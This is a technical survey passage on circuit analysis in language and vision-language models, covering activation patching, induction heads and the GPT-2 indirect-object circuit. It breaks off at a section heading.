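# From Language-Model Circuits to Multimodal Circuits: Methods, Precedents and Adaptations

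## What a circuit is, and what changes when a model also takes images

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name or counting the bananas in a photograph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, look for circuits because a whole network is too large to explain at once. They developed the idea around 2020 in work on image classifiers and applied it to text-only language models in 2021 and 2022. They have since applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text. Most of the methods come from the work on text-only models, so an account of multimodal circuits has to start with how a text model computes.

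### How a transformer completes a sentence

Almost all current language models are transformers. Given the text "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. We assume here that it produces four tokens, one per word. Each token has its own vector, the embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

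*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A component influences a later one by writing information to the stream, which the later one reads. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128, so many components can use the stream at once without interfering.

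Attention heads are the units that move information between positions. If the stream at position *i* holds the vector $x_i$, then (leaving out a scaling constant) a head adds to it

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\right).$$

The QK matrix compares the current position with every position the head can attend to, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. In the example, a head at "in" might put a weight of 0.7 on "Colosseum" and 0.1 on each of the other three tokens, including "in" itself. Its output at "in" is then mostly the OV matrix applied to the residual stream at "Colosseum".

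This split between where a head attends and what it copies makes heads easier to study but also limits them. Elhage and colleagues found that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because it cannot treat the three words as one combination.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the attention heads in each layer and processes each position separately. An MLP neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and, when active, adds another direction to it. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had no MLP layers, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

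At the last position, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model could reach "Rome" if early MLP layers add facts about the landmark at the position of "Colosseum", a later head carries the relevant fact to "in", and the unembedding converts it into a high logit for "Rome". Without attention, the stream at "in" would depend on that word alone and carry no information about the Colosseum.

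Analysts usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". This is useful for studying how the model picks the right city, because a component that raises the logits of all European cities equally doesn't change the difference.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

The term "circuit" comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations (often a single neuron) that responds to something people can name, such as a curve at a certain angle. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them in the trained network.

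Their evidence came largely from reading those weights. A curve detector has strong positive weights from earlier detectors of the same orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. Another circuit has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. A car detector takes input from window features at the top of its field of view and wheel features at the bottom.

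The car example also showed a problem with the approach. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and found one such neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so an analyst learns little from reading it.

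Transformers made the trouble worse. Elhage and colleagues had limited success finding MLP neurons with one clear meaning in language models, and nothing in a convolutional network resembles an attention head. They concentrated on heads, which they could describe by what they attend to and what they copy, and traced paths from input tokens through heads to the logits. (They also wrote of the "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head, a narrower use of the word that survives in the literature.)

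Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the component sense its usual definition in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of its computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They noted that this definition is coarser than that of Olah and colleagues. Its practical advantage is that the architecture determines the nodes in advance, so nobody has to discover the features first. The drawback is that a head may do several unrelated jobs, and knowing that it belongs to a circuit doesn't show which of them matters.

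Papers also differ on how small a circuit has to be. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025), a study of VLMs, defines a circuit as a minimal set of components and counts a head or neuron separately at each token position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set and test only that the set is sufficient. In what follows, a circuit's nodes are components until the discussion of transcoders, the sparse networks that researchers have recently used to return to features as nodes.

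### Intervening on a running model

Reading weights is hard in a model with billions of them, so most transformer work intervenes on activations instead. The central method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation in one run with its value from another run to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three forward passes.

This example of the procedure uses invented numbers. In the first run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" a logit of 10, a difference of +5. In the second, it reads "The Louvre is in" and gives "Rome" 9 and "Paris" 13, a difference of −4, and the analyst saves the activations. In the third, the analyst runs the Colosseum sentence again but replaces the output of the layer-5 MLP at the second token with the value saved from the Louvre run, and the model recomputes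 everything downstream. If the logit difference falls to −1, this one replacement accounts for 6 of the 9 points that separate the two sentences, so the component clearly carries information about which landmark it is. If patching a head at "is" moves the difference only from +5 to +4.9, that head contributes little to the distinction.

One can also patch the other way, putting the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run. The difference might then rise from −4 to −1, or 3 points of 9, which need not match the result in the first direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising, which tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and the second denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a component C fires only when both A and B carry the right information, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, while noising either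 one breaks the result. If C needs only one of them, noising A alone has no effect because B still carries the right information, while denoising either one restores the answer. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss parts of a circuit.

Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences above are in English, are about landmarks, and call for a place name. A component that makes the model answer with a city rather than, say, a country has nearly the same activation in both runs, so swapping that activation changes almost nothing, even if the component is important. To find that component, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a different pair of prompts, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of".

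Ablation, a blunter method than patching, removes a component's contribution without reference to a particular second sentence. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Zeroing the same MLP output might cut the logit difference from +5 to +0.5, but the analyst could not say whether the model lost the landmark, the language or just a constant that later layers rely on. Wang and colleagues made this objection, found zero ablation noisy in practice, and replaced activations with their average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation tests. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit at once also lets researchers run the circuit and compare it with the full model.

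One can patch any activation that two runs have in common, whether or not it comes from words, which is why these methods could be applied to VLMs.

### How images get into a language model

Generative VLMs follow two main designs. In the adapter design, an image encoder splits the image into patches and turns them into vectors, a small adapter maps these to the width of the language model's embeddings, and the resulting image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence. LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3 use this design. Inside the language model, each image token has its own residual stream, and the same attention heads and MLP layers process both image and text tokens.

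Gemma 3's encoder, for example, splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), average pooling then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection passes the resulting 256 vectors to the language model. Each of these vectors, or image tokens, thus corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

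Models of this design differ in their training, which may affect their circuits. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Qwen2-VL's decoder started from the weights of a text-only model, whereas Gemma 3's decoder learned from images during pre-training. One might therefore expect some form of the text model's circuits to survive in Qwen2-VL, but Gemma 3 had no finished text model to inherit circuits from.

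The cross-attention design keeps the image out of the text sequence. In BLIP (2022), the usual example, the text layers have additional attention heads that take queries from the text and keys and values from the image encoder's output. Image information can enter the text stream only through those heads, so they are a natural place for an analyst to intervene. The text layers never update the image vectors. T5Gemma 2 is a recent variation in which an encoder processes the image tokens along with the text, and each decoder block computes its own keys and values from the encoder's final states. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists later BLIP variants under a different design, in which a bridge module connects an encoder to a language model.

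### What an analyst can no longer take for granted

The most obvious change is that there are more positions. GPT-2 small, the text model in which Wang and colleagues found their indirect-object circuit, has 144 attention heads, so a four-token sentence gives 576 pairs of head and position to test. Putting 256 image tokens before the sentence would add 36,864 pairs, not counting MLP neurons. The number of image tokens can also vary with the settings. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens per image, and Gemma 3 can optionally cut awkwardly shaped or detailed images into several crops and encode each one. Anyone comparing activations across images will want to hold these settings fixed.

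Even then, the same position can hold different content in different images. In text, an analyst can write every prompt to one template, so that the second token is always the landmark and averages or swaps at that position make sense. But the fortieth image token may cover a dog's ear in one photograph and empty sky in the next. Nikankin and colleagues met this problem when they compared circuits for the same task in text and in images, because no single text position corresponds to a single image patch. For the positions that held the data itself, they compared only which heads and neurons took part, without matching positions.

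Image tokens also have no vocabulary. Gemma 3's text tokens come from a list of 262,000 entries, and every occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding. An image token is a continuous vector that may never occur again, which rules out some of the tools used on text. Elhage and colleagues could multiply out a head's matrices into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary (about 2.5 billion entries for about 50,000 tokens) and look up which words the head copies. Image tokens have no row in such a table. Changing one word, the easiest way to make a contrasting input, is also impossible with image tokens. *PaliGemma* (2024), on an earlier Google VLM, describes projecting image tokens to the same dimensions as vocabulary tokens so that the two can form one sequence, but this does not give an image vector a meaning in words. Lin and colleagues list interpreting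 visual embeddings in human terms among the problems that are new to multimodal models and need new methods.

A circuit found in the decoder alone starts partway through the computation, because the encoder has already processed the image and may have done much of the visual work. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a single encoder of 417 million parameters that was shared by the 4B, 12B and 27B models and kept frozen during training. Sharing the encoder makes it easier to compare decoders of different sizes, since they all receive the output of the same encoder, but the encoder's own circuits still need a separate study. The 12B version of Gemma 4 has no visual encoder and takes pixel patches directly into the decoder, so a decoder circuit could in principle run all the way from pixels to answer. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that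 this model scores 0.20 nats lower than a larger Gemma 4 model with an encoder on a measure of how much the image helps in predicting the accompanying text.

The last difference is the direction in which information flows. A text decoder is causal, so each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the patching example, the activations at "The" are therefore identical in the Colosseum and Louvre runs, and the analyst can rule out that position without an experiment. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of the 4B Gemma 3 model, notes that its image tokens attend to one another in both directions. A token from the top left corner can take in information from the bottom right within the first layer, so the analyst cannot use token order to rule out any image position. Before that layer, the encoder has already mixed information across patches. When patching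 shows that an image token matters, the relevant object may therefore lie outside that token's square of the picture.

PaliGemma also lets image tokens attend to the prompt text, so their activations can change with the question. In Gemma 3, the activations of an image placed before the question do not depend on the question, because image tokens cannot attend to later text.

These obstacles help to explain why circuits were extracted later from multimodal models than from language models. In a 2025 survey of the field, Lin and colleagues judged that methods from language models carry over with moderate adjustments, particularly where a model treats visual and textual inputs alike. Several groups had by then used interventions to find individual layers that matter when a VLM answers a question about a picture, but Lin and colleagues called extracting a whole circuit for a task "still an open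 problem" for multimodal models. Later that year, Nikankin and colleagues extracted circuits for five tasks in three VLMs, and the Gemma 3 study followed in early 2026 with circuits made of features.

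## Induction heads: how a two-head circuit was found and tested

Circuit analysis of language models began with pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in two-layer models with no MLPs. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair raises the probability that B comes next, usually written [A][B]…[A] → [B]. They named the second head an induction head because it infers from one case of B after A that B will follow A again.

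Soon afterwards, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether such heads account for most of what a language model learns from its context. Their evidence is much stronger for small models than for large ones, and researchers still disagree about the large ones.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, where each word is one token. "Mrs" is A and "Dursley" is B. The model may never have seen the name in training, so it has to find the name earlier in the text.

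The first of the two heads, in an earlier layer, is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. At "Dursley" it therefore writes a vector that stands for "Mrs". If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two words, and we leave out everything else in the residual stream, the stream at "Dursley" becomes

$$x_B=e_B+W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_A.$$

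The induction head sits in a later layer. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", this head scores every earlier position, and its score for "Dursley" has two parts:

$$e_A^{\top}W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,x_B=e_A^{\top}W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,e_B+e_A^{\top}W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_A.$$

The first part depends only on the two words themselves. The second compares the current word with the word before "Dursley". In an induction head, the product of the two matrices makes this second part large when those words are the same, so the head attends to "Dursley". The identity of B barely affects where the head attends. The head's own OV matrix then copies $e_B$ to the current position in a form that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "Dursley".

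A one-layer model can't do this. Without an earlier head, the stream at "Dursley" holds only $e_B$, and the score is $e_A^{\top}W_{QK}e_B$, which is the same whether the word before "Dursley" was "Mrs", "Mr" or "little". A head could learn in training that surnames tend to follow "Mrs" and favour all surnames, but its score can't depend on which one followed "Mrs" in this text. Attending to the first "Mrs" doesn't help either, because in a causal model the stream at that position doesn't depend on the next word.

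The current position supplies a query, and each position the head might attend to supplies a key. Here the earlier head changes the key at "Dursley", so Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, or K-composition. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different arrangement in GPT-2, in which an earlier head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first and copies its position. The later head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. In this arrangement the earlier head changes the query, and the resulting behaviour is the same.

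In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked the key-composition account in two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained even in these small models.

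### Recognizing an induction head by its behaviour

Olsson and colleagues could not read the matrices this way in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must show prefix matching, meaning it attends to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token. It must also show copying, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

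The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head may attend to a likely next word for other reasons, such as a general preference for surnames after "Mrs". In a random sequence, only the repetition makes one continuation more likely than another.

To compute the prefix-matching score, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times, and put a start token in front. The score is the average share of its attention that the head gives to the tokens an ideal induction head would attend to. If the sequence contains "lamp seven org", then at a later "seven" the ideal head gives all its attention to earlier copies of "org". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a version that is easier to write down. They take 50 random tokens and repeat them once, so that the second copy of token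 $i$ stands at position $50+i$. The token that followed its first copy stands at position $i+1$. With $A_{st}$ for the attention weight from position $s$ to position $t$, the score is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{50}A_{50+i,\,i+1}.$$

They scale the result to lie between 0 and 1 and average it over 1,000 random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues compute the copying score from a separate run on 25 random tokens. They pass the head's output directly through the unembedding, subtract the average logit, and set negative values to zero. They then divide the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

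In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, which means they attended to the right token but lowered its logit. There is also no natural cutoff for what counts as an induction head, because real heads have the two properties to varying degrees. Later studies take the top 1, 2 or 3% of heads.

### An abrupt change early in training

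Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This definition is broader than the usual one, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

In every model with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The paper places the rise at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens overall, and at about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. The score then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in models of every size.

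Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. During this window, the multi-layer models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A copying mechanism would produce both changes.

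All this shows only that two things happen at the same time. To intervene, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out induction. In these "smeared key" models, each head *h* blends the key at position *j* with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}.$$

Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the sigmoid function σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" now contains some information about "Mrs" without help from an earlier head. If induction drives the improvement, a one-layer model should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. The one-layer model did go through the abrupt change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its unmodified counterpart. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context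 learning. A large model could still use other mechanisms as well.

### What the ablations show

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero but kept all attention patterns from an unaltered run. This measures what the head contributes to later outputs, excluding its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction entirely through its effect on where later heads attend, so these ablations test the induction head itself and would miss the previous-token head's contribution.

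In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or context. When the model loses some of its general knowledge, context improves its predictions of those tokens more. The score therefore reflects more than one ability.

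Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head may disrupt a later MLP layer simply by changing the input it usually receives, and an MLP layer that normally uses two heads may still work with one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why. They did no ablations on the larger series because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model.

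For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on correlations and a few striking examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching next word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These heads seem to match A and B by meaning as well as by identity, which would let the same mechanism do much more than repeat text. A few chosen examples can't show how often that happens, and Olsson and colleagues graded them only as making the claim plausible. Their overall grading was as follows.

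| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "Medium" in the bottom right cell looks generous. The large models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so "at the same time" is less precise for the large models.

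Olsson and colleagues also raised an objection to their own case. The abrupt change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers through the residual stream in general. Many other mechanisms that need several heads would then appear alongside induction heads, and could be partly responsible for the rise in in-context learning. The one-layer smeared-key model is some evidence against this, since it improved without any layers to combine. But it is small, and large models have many more heads that could form other combinations.

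### Few-shot learning and the rival account

Researchers then tested induction heads on in-context learning in its narrower, more common sense, in which a prompt gives several solved examples and the model has to solve a new one. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, both far larger than the models ablated in the 2022 study. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

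One task was to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar", so guessing gives 50%. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%. Ablating the top 1% of heads, about 10 out of 1,024, cut this to 59.7%, while ablating as many random heads cut it only to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B's score fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with the top heads ablated and to 86.9% with random heads ablated. Results on ordinary language tasks were less consistent. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, the targeted ablation reduced the gain from having ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, the targeted ablation did no more damage than the random one.

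Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would predict, which for the letter strings meant attention to labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens. On the same "Foo" and "Bar" task, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads gave 65.3% in Llama-3-8B and 72.1% in InternLM2-20B. These results are close to those of full ablation, so the heads seem to matter because of which tokens they attend to.

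Yin and Steinhardt dispute that induction heads matter most here and argue instead for function-vector heads (FV heads). In 2023, two groups had found that the outputs of certain heads encode the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. They also found that adding this encoding to the model's activations makes the model do the task without useful examples. To score a head, Yin and Steinhardt average its output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, insert the average, and measure how much this restores the right answer. This is the denoising described above, with an averaged activation.

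In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector (FV) heads had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove FV heads, especially when many heads are ablated. Earlier studies had not accounted for this.

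Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector (FV) heads, then ablated FV heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining FV heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

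They got a different result with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed that measure more than ablating FV heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement thus comes from using one name for two abilities. The later parts of a long text often repeat earlier ones, whereas the answer to a few-shot prompt is often a word that hasn't occurred in it.

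The exclusion method shows that a large model can do without induction heads that have low FV scores, but it leaves heads that score high on both intact, so it can't show what induction-style attention contributes inside them. The two studies also used different models, and the letter strings of Crosbie and Shutova reward literal pattern matching more than most language tasks do. Neither study included the exclusion test on those strings in Llama-3-8B, which would be the obvious way to compare them. For few-shot learning on natural-language tasks, the evidence now suggests that FV heads have the larger influence.

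The two kinds of head may also be related. In the Pythia models, which have public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads first had high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They conjecture that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex FV mechanism. These heads may instead do both jobs at the end of training, with lower induction scores only because their attention is spread over more things. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would help decide between these explanations, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that experiment to others.

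### Why the heads form, and how they handle ambiguity

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why a model would learn this circuit suddenly, using a model simple enough for proofs. The model has two attention layers with one head each. It sees a list of labelled items and has to give the label of one of them. The researchers proved that, under idealized conditions, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these changes became large, and together they form an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the final item attend to the label that has copied information from a matching item, and the third outputs that label.

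Training only these three numbers gave nearly the same learning curve but was slightly faster. Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the entire data distribution, and that layers append their outputs to the stream instead of adding them. The model also has nothing to learn except induction. The result explains how the circuit can arise from ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't show whether other mechanisms arise alongside it in a language model.

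In real text, unlike in this task, the same A often has several different Bs. After "San Antonio" and "San Francisco", a head that follows the basic rule should divide its attention between "Antonio" and "Francisco" when "San" appears again. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They built sequences from blocks that contain the same random tokens in different orders. For example, "c" comes right before "a" in the block "b c a" but right before "b" in "c b a". The model therefore has to identify the current block to predict the next token.

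All three models learned to do so from the sequence alone. Some induction heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to every earlier successor regardless of the block. Saanum and colleagues call these heads static. Others, in later layers, came to attend to successors from the right kind of block as the sequence went on, and they call these adaptive. In a sentence about visiting both cities whose context pointed to San Antonio, an adaptive head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model favoured "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to both names. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance on the random sequences and severely hurt the largest model's performance. Saanum and colleagues did not separate out FV heads, but the right answer in this task is always a token to copy, so one would expect induction to matter.

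The adaptive heads appear to rely on a richer version of the key described above. If the stream at A already contains information about the token before A, a previous-token head also passes that to B, and a chain of such heads can carry information from several tokens back. Saanum and colleagues found what they called context-matching heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current block is the same as the one before it. One of them, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When they ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right block. They found the same kinds of head in four other small models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2.

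### A test that doesn't require reading weights

Later researchers adopted the test on repeated random tokens, whatever their views on in-context learning. It requires only a few runs of the model and its attention weights, so anyone can apply it to a new model within minutes. Olsson and colleagues had checked it in small models without MLPs, where both scores agreed well with measures computed directly from the QK and OV matrices. Tom Lieberum used the same criterion to find probable induction heads in public models such as GPT-2 XL. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in an unexpected role in their indirect-object circuit, and researchers have since looked for them in speech models.

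In larger models, nobody has confirmed the circuit behind most of these heads, so Crosbie and Shutova call theirs "behavioural induction heads" and treat the score as a proxy. A high score also doesn't show what a head does on a given task, because the static and adaptive heads in Qwen2.5 passed the same test, as did the head that matched words across three languages. To find out, an analyst has to intervene while the model is doing the task.

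## The indirect-object circuit: tracing 26 heads back from the output

In 2022, Wang and colleagues set out to explain a whole behaviour of an ordinary language model, from the input tokens to the logits. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They first found the heads that directly affect the output, then the heads that affect those, and continued back to heads that respond to the repeated name. Some of the heads they found were induction heads, serving a function nobody had described before.

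### The task and the measure

Wang and colleagues label four positions in the sentence. "Mary" is at IO, the first "John" at S1 (S for subject), the second "John" at S2, and the final "to" at END, where the model predicts the next word. The word right after the first "John", here "went", also matters, and they call its position S1+1.

The sentences came from 15 templates, each with two versions, one naming the indirect object first and the other naming the subject first. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, so token positions line up across sentences from the same template.

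The main measure was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. "John" gets a small fraction of that, so roughly half the probability must go to other words. The difference between the two measures matters when other researchers score the same task differently.

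### The proposed algorithm and its heads

Wang and colleagues attribute a three-step algorithm to the model:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The algorithm gets the right answer without using the meaning of "gave", because in all of these sentences the giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's occurs once.

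The heads that carry it out fall into seven classes, listed below in roughly the order information passes through them. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
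| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly takes over if the name movers are missing |

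In total, the circuit has 26 heads, or 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. The figures here come from the November 2022 preprint. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2023, Wang and colleagues give 28 heads, also in seven classes. They don't explain the difference in either abstract.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters but not how. Suppose patching head 7.9 lowers the logit difference. The head might normally lower the logit for "John" directly, or it might change where a later head attends, and so affect the logits through that head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to distinguish these cases. It changes what one component sends to another and blocks the sender's influence through other heads.

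The method needs a sender, a receiver and two sentences. The first sentence is the usual one about Mary and John. The second follows the same template but has three different names, for instance "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so that no name repeats. The analyst then runs the model four times:

1. Run the second sentence and save all activations.
2. Run the first sentence and save all activations.
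3. Run the first sentence again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its value from run 2, but recompute the MLPs and the layer norms (which rescale the stream before a component reads it). Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the first sentence once more without the change to the sender. Give the receiver the recorded input, let the model recompute everything downstream, and measure the logit difference.

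The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head. It can also be the final residual stream, in which case the fourth run only has to turn that stream into logits. If $D(x)$ is the normal logit difference on sentence $x$, and $D_{h\to r}(x,x')$ is the one from the fourth run, with $x'$ as the second sentence, then the effect of the path from sender $h$ to receiver $r$ is

$$\Delta_{h\to r}=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{h\to r}(x,x')-D(x)\right].$$

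Wang and colleagues averaged this over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A strongly negative value means the path normally carries information that favours the right name.

The third run holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route through them. Routes through MLPs stay open, and Wang and colleagues count these as direct. An arrow between two heads in their circuit may therefore represent a signal that several MLP layers have altered in between.

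### The heads that write the name

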